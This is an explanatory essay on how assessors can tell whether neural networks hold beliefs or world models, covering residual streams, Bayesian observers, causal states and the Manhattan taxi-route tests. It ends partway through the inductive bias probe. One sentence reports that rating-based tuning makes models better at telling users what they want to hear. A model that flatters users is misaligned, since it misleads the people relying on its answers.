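# How to assess the beliefs of AI systems that represent the world in vectors

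## Beliefs held as vectors instead of sentences

Assessing an AI system's beliefs means finding out what the system takes the world to be like, and how firmly. The systems discussed here are neural networks, which are programs that turn an input into an output through long chains of simple arithmetic. Their behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set through a training procedure rather than by hand. A network that completes "Paris is in" with "France" therefore has weights and, while it runs, vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, but no file containing that sentence. An assessor has to translate those vectors into claims about the world without a dictionary.

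Philosophers of mind use "belief" broadly. To believe something is roughly to take it to be the case (*Belief*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006), which doesn't require reflection. Most adults believe that they have heads but seldom think about it. Whether the word fits language models, the systems that continue a text, is contested, though *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found it a useful description of highly capable ones. An assessment can begin with a thin sense of the word, in which a system has a belief if something inside it represents the world as being one way rather than another and its predictions depend on that representation.

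### A stored sentence and a map

On one old view, a belief is a stored sentence. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a version in which people think in an internal "language of thought", and someone believes that water is H2O if a sentence with that content is in their "belief box", ready for use in reasoning and planning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a robot that stores a machine-language sentence about water and retrieves it when asked what water is made of. If AI systems worked this way, an assessor could find their beliefs by searching the stored sentences.

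The other picture comes from F. P. Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, who in 1929 described a belief as a "map by which we steer". A map must be limited to guide action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Frank Ramsey* (2019) quotes his remark that a map we claim to extend to infinity is no longer a map, since we can neither take it in nor steer by it.

Beliefs held like a map change differently from beliefs held as sentences. Moving a mountain north on a map also changes its distance from the coast and the direction from it to the oasis. In a list of sentences, changing "the peak is 15 km north of the river" to "20 km" leaves every other sentence as it was until someone works out the consequences. But a list can hold two inconsistent beliefs, which a single map cannot easily do. Nor can a map easily show "some lakes east of the mountain" without fixing how many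 there are and what shape they have. If an AI system's beliefs are map-like, an assessor can learn little from the answer to one question without also asking the related questions that the same map should settle.

Neural networks belong to a tradition called connectionism, which explains thinking by activity that flows through many connected units. Some philosophers have argued that such a network has no separable beliefs at all. Whether or not they are right, a map is a better model for what follows than a list of sentences, though a network is literally neither, because training shapes a network by how well it predicts and doesn't supply a list of statements to store.

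### From text to activations

Language models are the most closely studied case. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) describes how they process text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into an initial vector, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. At the end, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one.

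These models are transformers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "in" picks up information from "New", "Orleans" and "is". A small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. The model predicts the next word using only the final vector of the last token, so any information in the text that affects the prediction has to reach that vector.

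An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer for one input. In a transformer the layers do not overwrite each other's work. Each adds its result to a running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. At any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and all the layer outputs so far. In small models it has hundreds of numbers, in large ones up to tens of thousands. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in one line:

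$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and the two $\Delta$ terms are what that layer adds. After the last layer, $L$, the model computes its prediction from the stream:

$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

LN rescales the vector, the matrix $W_U$ turns it into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

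A network keeps the same weights from one input to the next but computes new activations each time. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes the weights as storing facts as associations, so that a pattern representing a person can cause a layer to add a pattern representing that person's profession. A fact can therefore be in the weights without being in the current activations, much as a person believes many things they are not thinking about. Reading the activations reveals only what the current input has brought up.

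To train a model on prediction, developers feed it the beginning of a passage, compare its prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjust the weights slightly so that this token would get a higher probability next time. They repeat this over a large part of the internet. Truth and geography are not part of the training objective, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains why training can still produce an internal order that matches the world. Writers refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by its name, colour and place in San Francisco, in many languages, and similar text tends to follow. A model that responds to all these phrases with a common internal pattern predicts better than one that treats them as unrelated. Distinguishing this bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge also improves prediction, since different text follows.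 Training favours distinctions that help predict the next token, and many of those are distinctions between things in the world.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model could track the truth even though it is trained to predict sequences. They reply to critics who infer from this training that a model cannot really know anything, saying that the inference confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans still track the truth in at least some domains. This comparison doesn't establish whether a given model does. After the first phase of training, developers usually adjust a model according to how people rate its answers, and Herrmann and Levinstein note that this also makes it better at telling users what they want to hear. A model's statement of what it believes is also a product of training, so an assessor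 has to check it like any other output.

### Why no single number stands for "Paris is in France"

Herrmann and Levinstein use a toy case in which an activation has only two numbers. The following invented figures show how such a pair can encode a fact that can't be read from either number alone.

| Sentence | Activation | Sum of the two numbers | Second minus first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (5, 2) | 7 | −3 |
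| Cairo is in Egypt | (1, 6) | 7 | 5 |
| Paris is in Egypt | (4, −1) | 3 | −5 |
| Cairo is in France | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 |

No cut-off on the first number separates the true sentences from the false ones, because its values in descending order (5, 4, 1 and 0) belong to a true, a false, a true and a false sentence. The second number fails in the same way. The sum of the two numbers does separate them, since it is 7 for both true sentences and 3 for both false ones. Geometrically, the sum measures how far an activation lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1), so that direction represents the difference between true and false. The difference between the two numbers represents which city the sentence is about, and is negative for Paris and positive for Cairo. Each number therefore helps to represent both truth and city. This is a distributed representation, which Hinton (1986) defined as one where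 each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements and each element takes part in representing many entities.

Even the choice of axes is arbitrary. If we turn them by 45 degrees, the activation for "Paris is in France" becomes (7, −3), apart from a change of scale. Every output stays the same if the weights that read from the activation are turned too. Elhage and colleagues make this point about the residual stream in general, which could be rotated along with all the matrices that interact with it without changing the model's behavior. So a question such as "what does the 412th number stand for?" may not have an answer, even though questions about directions can.

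Real activations contain more features than the table shows. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues describe an activation as a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature present in the input. They trained very small networks to represent five features with two numbers. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, the network could store extra ones along overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, where the presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of others. Anyone who reads a value off a direction in a large model has to expect some of this noise.

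Models don't represent every property along a straight line. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists properties for which researchers have found directions, including the relation between a country and its capital. But some models represent days of the week on a circle and the numbers in an addition problem on a spiral. One study of two models found no linear representation for rarer pairings, such as a company and its chief executive. Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim that a property is represented linearly has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, definition of the property and set of test inputs.

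### How far evidence should move a belief

Beliefs come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and Bayes' rule states how a credence in a hypothesis $H$ should change on evidence $E$:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

$P(H)$ is the prior, the credence in the hypothesis before the evidence. $P(E \mid H)$ is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and $P(E)$ is that probability averaged over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors.

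Suppose someone has picked one of two coins at random and keeps tossing it. Coin A lands heads three times in four and coin B once in four. The hidden state is which coin was picked. Before any toss, the credence in A and the forecast for heads are both 50%. If the first toss lands heads, Bayes' rule raises the credence in A to 0.75 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 75%, and the forecast for heads on the next toss rises to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%. If the second toss then lands tails, both figures return to 50%.

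An ideal observer is a calculation of this sort. It updates by Bayes' rule from a stated prior and the same evidence that the system received. Assessors can use it to measure a system's predictive responsiveness, which is the degree to which its predictions change in the direction and by the amount that the evidence supports. After one head, a system that moves its forecast from 50% to about 62% does well. One that stays at 50% has not responded to the toss, and one that goes to 95% has moved in the right direction but much too far.

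How far a forecast should move depends on the prior. An observer who began with a credence of 90% in coin A would forecast heads at 70% before the first toss and at only about 73% after it. Small movements can therefore be correct, and an assessor who has not stated a prior cannot tell a system that updates too little from one that already had good reason to expect what it saw.

### Where a correct answer can come from

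In the coin case there are only two states, and both are known. With a trained network, the assessor does not know whether anything inside corresponds to such states. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner by turning camera images into motor commands. If the network computes the robot's position on a floor plan and uses that position to set the motor commands, then the floor plan is its model of the room. More generally, a world model is an internal organisation that sorts inputs by the state of the world that produced them and supports predictions about that world. The paper also gives a formal definition.

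A system can give correct answers from memory, without a model of its subject. Li and colleagues point out that a programmer could write a perfect predictor of tic-tac-toe boards as a table that lists every sequence of moves with its result, and they find it unhelpful to say that such a table has a model of the game. A system can also rely on surface regularities. A program that has only counted which words follow "the best pet is a" will produce "dog" without any further information about pets. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the same language model can recite fragments of its training text, rely on word statistics and use richer internal structure, depending on the task. The mixture can also change during training. Researchers have seen small networks memorise their examples for a long time and then, rather suddenly, begin to answer new cases correctly, usually while becoming simpler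 inside.

*MicroLens* (2026) describes an experiment that seems to show this difference. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small language model from Google with 34 layers, had to complete sentences such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer, Austin, takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The experiment used a "lens", a tool that translates activations into words, to find the layer at which each name first appeared among the five strongest words. On the 25 American items that the model got right, the state appeared before the capital in 92% of cases, typically at layers 23 and 27 respectively. The model also got 30 of 51 items about cities in the rest of the world right. On those 30, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country, or earlier, in 77% of cases, as one would expect if the model had memorised a direct link from city to capital.

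Anyone who graded only the answers would have given both groups the same credit. The order of layers is suggestive evidence at best, because a lens may detect a name only after the network has begun to use it, or may miss it. Changing the activation is a stronger test. In an earlier experiment that *MicroLens* cites, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the internal representation of "Texas" with that of "California" in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the answer changed to Sacramento.

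Someone assessing a person's beliefs would offer a choice of bets, such as a dollar if one claim is true or a dollar if another is, and watch which one the person takes. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works for a language model, because it cannot receive the money and may not care about it. But unlike a psychologist, someone assessing a model can inspect every weight and activation, alter any of them, and run the model again from the same condition with no memory of the last run. The weights and activations don't come with labels for what they represent, though. The sum in the toy table might track truth or how often a city and a country appear together in print, and four sentences are too few to tell which.

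The assessor first proposes a testable candidate world model, which specifies the states the world can be in and what to predict in each, and checks whether the system makes the same predictions from different inputs when the same state lies behind them. The next step is to combine the system's responses, which may disagree, into one estimate of its credence. The assessor then tries to read the states, or the truth of a statement, from the system's activations, and alters those activations to test whether the system uses the information found there. Finally, the assessor gives the system new evidence and compares how far its predictions move with how far an ideal observer's would. The assessor needs all these results before asking whether the word "belief" applies to the system.

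## Stating the world model to be tested

A large network computes so many numbers that an assessor who decides only afterwards what counts as a match will almost certainly find one. Li and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which someone applies an arbitrary function to the activations and calls the output the network's model of the world. No observation could count against such a claim. The assessor therefore has to write down a candidate world model before examining the system, in enough detail that some results would refute it.

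The candidate world model can be a set of states and a mapping instead of a list of sentences. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of states, $\Phi$, and a mapping $\phi$ that assigns every input $x$ to a state $\phi(x)$. One of its examples is a walk along a line, which here has five positions. The walk begins at position 1, each move is "left", "right" or "stay", and moves off either end are illegal. An input is a sequence of moves, and its state is the position where the sequence ends. "Right" and "right, right, left" are therefore different inputs with the same state, position 2.

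Text can be treated the same way. In stories about where someone keeps a key, the states could be "in the drawer" and "on the shelf". The mapping would send both "Ben put the key in the drawer" and "Ben put the key on the shelf, then moved it to the drawer" to the drawer state. The states could have any names, since it only matters which inputs share a state.

A world model stated like this has consequences for every quantity $y$ that depends only on the state, so $y = g(\phi(x))$ for some function $g$. For the walk, $y$ could be whether it ended left of the centre, but not whether its first move was "stay". Some states are continuous. For planets orbiting a sun, Vafa and colleagues take the state to be the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Two inputs will almost never share exactly the same continuous state, so the assessor also has to say which functions $g$ are allowed,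 for example only those that change smoothly with the state.

### The world, the data and the network

In this version the mapping starts from the inputs. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* calls this a more modest choice than mapping from states of the world itself. Li and colleagues do map from states of the world, and their definition keeps the world separate from the data a network receives about it. Their example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons (single numbers in the activation) turned out to track whether the review was favourable.

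| Symbol | Meaning | In the review network |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ | the world | people with feelings about products, writing reviews |
| $\alpha$ | observation, which turns the world into data | writing and collecting the reviews |
| $X$ | the input data | the text of a review |
| $f_1$ | the first part of the network | the calculations that lead to the neurons |
| $Z$ | the internal activations | the values of the neurons |
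| $f_2$ | the rest of the network | the final calculations |
| $Y$ | the output | the next character |
| $M$ | the candidate world model | the writer's sentiment |
| $\varphi_1$ | the mapping from the world to the model | a human reader's judgement of the sentiment |
| $g$ | the mapping from activations to the model | reading off the value of one neuron |

The activations contain the world model $M$ if

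$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

The small circles mean "applied after", so the right-hand side runs from right to left. We observe the world, run the first part of the network on the observation, and read the result with $g$. The left-hand side maps the world directly to the model. The network has the model if both sides give the same result. For the reviews, this means the neuron's value agrees with what a human reader would say about the writer's mood.

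The definition doesn't require a complete description of the world, and nobody could write down equations for the people who review products. The assessor needs only one fact about them, such as whether they were pleased, and some way of finding it out. A reviewer's mood, which is part of $W$, can differ from what the text $X$ suggests, since a sarcastic review can consist entirely of praise. An assessor who confuses the two might credit a network with a model of the reviewers when it had only counted friendly words.

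Li and colleagues add restrictions because the equation alone is too easy to satisfy. Both $g$ and $\varphi_1$ must come from classes of simple functions that the assessor fixes in advance. For $g$, the class is often the linear functions, which are weighted sums of the activation's numbers. If $g$ were very complicated, it might itself compute what the assessor wants to attribute to the network. Simplicity is harder to define for $\varphi_1$, which takes the world as its input. Li and colleagues suggest functions that a person can understand and describe, but concede that this class is vague.

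### When a match is trivial

Even a simple $g$ can recover something that the network never had to compute. Li and colleagues call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple function recovers it from the input data. The walk along the line fails this condition if the assessor reads the position number with a linear function. Illegal moves never occur, so the position is always one plus the number of "right" moves minus the number of "left" moves, which is already a linear function of the input.

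A less obvious case is a table of how often words occur near each other, which contains a rough linear model of which capital belongs to which country before any network has processed it. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found linear representations of places and dates inside language models, but Li and colleagues think it would take more work to show that these representations are learned. The comparison is inexact because a language model receives running text, not a table of counts, but it still puts the burden of proof on the assessor.

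Another case comes from a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens about systems that change by a fixed rule. Suppose a system's full state takes $n$ numbers to describe and an observer records only one number at each step. Under mild conditions, $2n+1$ successive readings are enough to reconstruct a smoothly distorted copy of the full state. A pendulum's state takes two numbers, its angle and its speed, so five successive readings would normally be enough. Finding the pendulum's full state inside a network that received long runs of readings would be less impressive than it looks, because the readings already contain that information.

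A match can also be trivial because the world model is easy to recover from the output. If developers train a network to label reviews as positive or negative, we should expect its activations to encode sentiment. Li and colleagues call a world model *emergent* if no simple function recovers it from the output. Sentiment is emergent in a network that predicts the next character of a review, because you can tell little about the writer's mood from a single character. Other researchers use "emergent" differently, for abilities that appear suddenly during training.

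A model can pass all these conditions and still play no part in what the network does. Imagine activations in two halves, where the first half contains a perfect map and the later layers read only the second. Li and colleagues therefore add a causal condition, in two strengths. A model is causally complete if its state fixes the network's whole output. They doubt that anyone will find such a model inside ChatGPT, though it may be possible for small artificial tasks. The weaker condition asks only that the state fix some aspect of the output. Radford and colleagues held the sentiment neuron at zero and the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one the text became positive. The neuron doesn't determine the next character, but it does influence the tone. (A later paper questioned how much the neuron contributes to prediction, with unclear results.)

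Li and colleagues suspect that an assessor can hope to find only a *local* world model in a general-purpose system, one that holds for some part of the world and not elsewhere. For example, a system could keep track of objects in short stories about rooms but have nothing comparable for chemistry. The hypothesis should therefore state the range of inputs it covers. It should also state how good the match must be, since real networks satisfy the equation only approximately. In a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello, researchers have found both an internal model of the board and brittle rules of thumb that also affect its predictions.

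### States defined by what can follow

These conditions apply to a candidate that the assessor already has, and don't specify how to choose its states. For systems that predict sequences, a principled method defines the states without using words for things in the world. It puts two histories in the same state if they have the same possible futures.

The idea comes from the theory of formal languages, where *Linear automaton transformations* (Nerode, 1958) is a standard reference. Given a set of legal sequences, two beginnings are equivalent if the same continuations are legal after both. The number of groups of equivalent beginnings is the smallest number of states a machine needs to recognise the legal sequences. On the five-position line, "right" leads to position 2 and "right, right" to position 3. Any one move is legal from both positions, but "left, left" is legal from position 3 and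 illegal from position 2, so the two beginnings belong to different states.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, extend this to random processes. They put two histories $h$ and $h'$ in the same *causal state* if

$$P(\text{future} \mid h) = P(\text{future} \mid h')$$

for every possible future, however long. One can build these groups in steps. First sort the histories by the probabilities they give for the next symbol, then split each group by the next two symbols, then by the next three, and so on until nothing more splits. If each legal move on the line is equally likely, the first step yields three groups: position 1, position 5, and the three positions in between. The second step separates all five.

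Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states predict the future as well as the entire history does. Any other way of sorting histories that predicts equally well needs at least as much memory, measured as the average number of bits needed to specify the current state. A sorting that needs no more memory than the causal states is identical to them, except for histories that have probability zero. Shalizi and Crutchfield use "causal" in a weaker sense than Li and colleagues do, to mean that one kind of event regularly leads to another, which can be established without intervening on anything.

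The proofs assume that the exact probability of every sequence is available, that the statistics of the process stay constant over time, and that nothing outside the process's own past helps to predict it. Ordinary text meets none of these assumptions well, and nobody can list the causal states of English. An assessor can calculate causal states for small artificial processes, and can apply the principle to a restricted subject.

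When a system acts on its surroundings, what happens next depends on what it does. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) describes the state of an environment by the outcomes of possible experiments, called tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of those observations if the system takes those actions. A *predictive state representation* is a list of such predictions that is sufficient to calculate the prediction for every other test.

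Their example is an environment with five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the system one step left or right at random (at either end, it may stay put), and "reset" sends it to the far right. The only informative observation is a 1, which appears when someone resets a system that is already at the far right. The probability of getting a 1 on reset is 1 immediately after a reset, 0.5 after one or two floats, and 0.375 after three, so this test alone can't distinguish one float from two. A second test, "float, then reset", can distinguish them, because the probability of a 1 is 0.5 after one float and 0.375 after two. The current predictions for these two tests are enough to predict everything about this environment, though the rule for updating them is complicated. Even if predictions must be combined linearly, the number of tests needed never exceeds the number of hidden states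 in the smallest standard model of the environment. An assessor can therefore write a hypothesis entirely in terms of possible actions and observations, without first guessing what the hidden positions are.

### An example with two hidden states

Suppose a machine is always in state A or state B, and an observer sees only the symbols it prints. At each step it prints "1" with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B, and otherwise prints "0". It then switches to the other state with probability 0.1. The hidden state can therefore change after every symbol, unlike the coin in the earlier example.

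The observer begins with even odds and sees a "1". By Bayes' rule the credence that the machine was in A when it printed the symbol is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.727$$

The machine may have switched since then, so the credence that it is now in A is 0.9 × 0.727 + 0.1 × 0.273, or about 0.682. The probability of another "1" is then 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3, or about 0.641.

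Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the general rule, which does both steps at once. Let $\eta$ be the belief state, which is the list of probabilities for the hidden states, and let $T^{(x)}$ be a table with the probability of printing symbol $x$ and moving to each state from each state. After seeing $x$, the new belief state is

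$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}, \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.08 \\ 0.03 & 0.27 \end{pmatrix}$$

where multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, adds up the entries above the line so that the new probabilities sum to one. In the table for "1", the entry 0.72 is 0.8 × 0.9, the probability of printing "1" in state A and staying there. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the numerator is (0.375, 0.175), and dividing by the total of 0.55 gives (0.682, 0.318), as before.

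The machine has two hidden states, but a good predictor of its output needs more than two. After two symbols there are four possible histories, and each leads to a different credence in A and so to a different forecast. Shai and colleagues point out that predicting data typically takes a larger structure than generating it. The hypothesis to test is therefore that the system keeps track of the belief state, which Shai and colleagues have looked for inside transformers, rather than a simple switch between A and B. In general, infinitely many hidden models generate the same process, so A and B are not the only possible description of it. For example, splitting A into two states that behave identically would produce exactly the same sequences.

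### Choosing rivals in advance

A system's forecasts can agree with this belief state because the system tracks it, or because the system uses a cruder method that gives nearly the same numbers. The assessor should therefore write down what the cruder methods would predict. One such method uses only the last symbol, and another uses the number of "1"s but ignores their order. The table gives the best forecast of a further "1" that each method can make.

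| Symbols seen | Belief state | Last symbol only | Number of "1"s only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.690 | 0.641 | 0.690 |
| 1, 0 | 0.502 | 0.439 | 0.527 |
| 0, 1 | 0.553 | 0.641 | 0.527 |
| 0, 0 | 0.390 | 0.439 | 0.390 |

Testing on "1, 1" can't distinguish the belief state from the count, since they give the same forecast. After "0, 1" all three forecasts differ, but the gap between 0.553 and 0.527 is small enough that a noisy measurement could miss it. Longer histories make the difference easier to detect. The belief state gives 0.663 after three "0"s followed by three "1"s and 0.396 after the same symbols in reverse order, while the count gives the same forecast for both. After writing down the rival models, the assessor can choose the inputs on which their forecasts differ most.

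For a system trained to predict the next token, an obvious alternative to the proposed world model is one that tracks only which tokens may come next. Vafa and colleagues define this alternative for Othello by grouping all boards that allow the same legal moves. Two quite different boards can belong to the same group. A system that tracked only the group would never make an illegal move, so a perfect record of legal moves doesn't show that a system represents the board. Pairs of games that lead to different boards with the same legal moves can distinguish the two models, and Vafa and colleagues base a measurement on them.

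The same gap appears with probabilities. Shai and colleagues describe a process that repeats "0", "1" and a random digit. After an observer who joined at an unknown point has seen "0, 1", the next digit must be the random one, so the forecast for "1" is 50%. After "1, 0", the observer can't tell which of two places the process has reached, and the forecast is again 50%. But the digit after that is certain to be "0" if the observer saw "0, 1", and has a 75% chance of being "1" if the observer saw "1, 0". A system that stored only its forecast for the next digit would lose the difference between these cases, making its later forecasts less accurate.

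Rival scientific models can be harder to tell apart. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's mechanics both predict a planet's position almost perfectly, so a system that predicts positions accurately could be using either. Newton's mechanics also gives the force on the planet, so asking about forces could show whether a system uses Newtonian states or has only learned the shapes of orbits.

### States that are too coarse or too fine

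The assessor can also get the states wrong. Suppose the hypothesis for the five-position line has only two states, "at an end" and "in the middle". A system that has learned all five positions will correctly treat positions 2 and 3 differently, but the test will count this as an error because the hypothesis puts both positions in the same state. If the hypothesis has only one state, the test can't check whether the system distinguishes between states.

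Too many states cause the opposite error. If the hypothesis assigns "right" and "right, right, left" to different states because the routes differ, a system that correctly represents them as one state will appear to miss a distinction. If every input has its own state, any function of the input fits the hypothesis, and the assessor can't check whether the system treats equivalent inputs alike.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that any way of sorting histories that predicts as well as the causal states either matches them or subdivides them. A hypothesis that merges two causal states therefore loses some information about the future, while one that only splits them loses none but adds distinctions that don't improve prediction.

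The right number of states also depends on how far ahead the system has to predict. If only the next move counts, the three groups on the line do as well as the five positions and need less memory, so an assessor can't fault a system for using them. In Othello, even the whole board can distinguish more states than the predictions require. Once every square is full, no legal move remains, whichever colour has won, so a system trained only to predict moves doesn't need to distinguish a win for black from a win for white. An assessor who wants to know whether the system represents the winner has to include the winner in the hypothesis, and then ask for something that depends on it, such as which colour has more pieces.

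## Testing whether predictions respect the state of the world

Developers usually grade a sequence predictor by how often its next prediction is correct, or at least legal. A high grade is weak evidence that the system tracks the states of a candidate world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row earlier. The only illegal move is to play in a full column. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

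Perfect accuracy on next moves would be enough to show that a system's predictions respect the state. If its set of possible next moves is exactly right after every sequence, it is also right about every longer continuation, because an illegal continuation has to contain a first illegal move. But no test covers every sequence, and a system can be nearly perfect at predicting the next move while having almost no information about the state. Vafa and colleagues describe two Connect-4 boards with the same legal next moves. The shortest sequence that is legal on one and illegal on the other has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both.

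### Comparing whole continuations

The 2024 paper therefore tests longer continuations, with states defined by their legal continuations as in formal language theory.

The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the system allows the same continuations after each. On the five-position line, "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so the system should allow the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states. A system fails this test if it allows "left, left" after both "right" and "right, right", because that continuation is legal only after the second.

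The distinction test produces two scores, recall and precision. Recall measures what share of the continuations that really separate the two states also separate them in the system's predictions. Precision measures what share of the continuations that separate them in the system's predictions really do. An assessor needs this test as well as the compression test, because the random Connect-4 program passes every compression test by treating all sequences alike, but its recall is zero.

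Trained networks give every token a nonzero probability, so the test needs a threshold for which tokens count as allowed. Vafa and colleagues set it at 1%. For the compression test, they sampled 30 complete continuations from the network after one sequence in a pair, then checked whether every token in them also had a probability above 1% after the other sequence. The pair failed if any token fell below the threshold.

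### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment used taxi rides in New York. Each training sequence gave a starting intersection and a destination, followed by the directions to drive, such as "east" or "north". The true world model is a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and the state is the current intersection together with the destination. They trained transformers on shortest paths, "noisy" shortest paths (for which they randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic), and random walks.

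All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of places were valid, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues also trained a probe, a small model that recovers a chosen property from another network's activations, and it identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The networks did worse on the new tests.

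| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% |
| Noisy shortest paths | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% |

The random-walk network distinguished different places almost perfectly, but about half the time it treated two routes to the same place differently. When Vafa and colleagues checked only one turn ahead, it scored 100% on this second test, called compression, because the errors appeared only in longer continuations.

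Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by each network's routes to make the errors visible. They kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever a route allowed it. When a route took an impossible turn, they added whichever false street let the route continue for longest. The map from 6,400 random-walk routes contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors inserted at the network's own error rate. That map stayed much closer to the real one, so random errors in following a correct map do not fully explain the network's mistakes.

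They then forced detours on the networks. Each turn a network chose had a fixed probability of being replaced by a random legal turn, and the network continued from there. When the probability was 1%, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% for the shortest-path network. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so roughly a third of routes would have met at least one detour. That is close to the share lost, so a single detour apparently ruined most of the routes it occurred in. The noisy network had longer routes and a larger drop, which fits this pattern. The random-walk network lost few valid routes at 1%, and it still completed 74% of its routes when detours replaced three turns in four.

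When there was a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, only two of the three navigation networks were fragile. MIT's press article *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* instead reported that detours made all the navigation models fail, and quoted Vafa as saying that closing 1% of streets cut accuracy to 67%, although the 1% in the experiment was the chance of a detour and not the share of streets closed.

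Training data made a similar difference in Othello, where a network trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and one trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98. Champions avoid bad moves, so their games contain much less information about which moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored 0.21 on compression. It often accepted a further statement after one set of clues and rejected the same statement after an equivalent set.

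### How much the compression scores show

A single bad turn among the hundreds in 30 continuations makes a pair of routes fail, so a compression score of 0.50 doesn't mean that half the map is wrong. A pair can also fail when its two forecasts are almost identical but fall on either side of the threshold, as when a network gives a turn a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) calls such thresholds sensitive and avoids them by using adversarial sequences, which are inputs chosen to make the system fail. Vafa and colleagues did try other thresholds and other rules for what counts as allowed.

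A network trained only on shortest paths is unlikely to give a legal but wasteful turn more than a 1% probability, and the distinction test counts this as an error about the streets. The low recall of the two shortest-path networks may therefore partly reflect how taxis drive. This can't explain the failures after detours or the compression score of the random-walk network, whose training data were full of wasteful turns.

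Later work suggests that the training objective is partly responsible for the poor scores of 2024. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained transformers on the same random walks but also required them to predict their own next internal vector, and reported more accurate and more compact world models. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that training a network to predict several tokens at once improved its compression score. The 2024 scores are therefore evidence about particular networks and training methods, and they don't set a limit for transformers.

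### The inductive bias probe

Compression and distinction describe a fixed system doing the task it was built for, but people use large pretrained networks, often called foundation models, as a starting point for other tasks. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues proposed testing what such a network learns from a few examples of a new task. Their method relies on inductive bias, the kinds of pattern a learner tends to adopt when the examples fit more than one. If every possible rule were equally likely, no learner could beat another on average at guessing unseen cases. A learner that generalises well from little data must therefore favour some rules over others, and one that has learned a world model should favour rules that depend on the states in that model.

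They call the method an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read any activations. With a finite set of states it works as follows.

1. Write down the states and the mapping from inputs to states.
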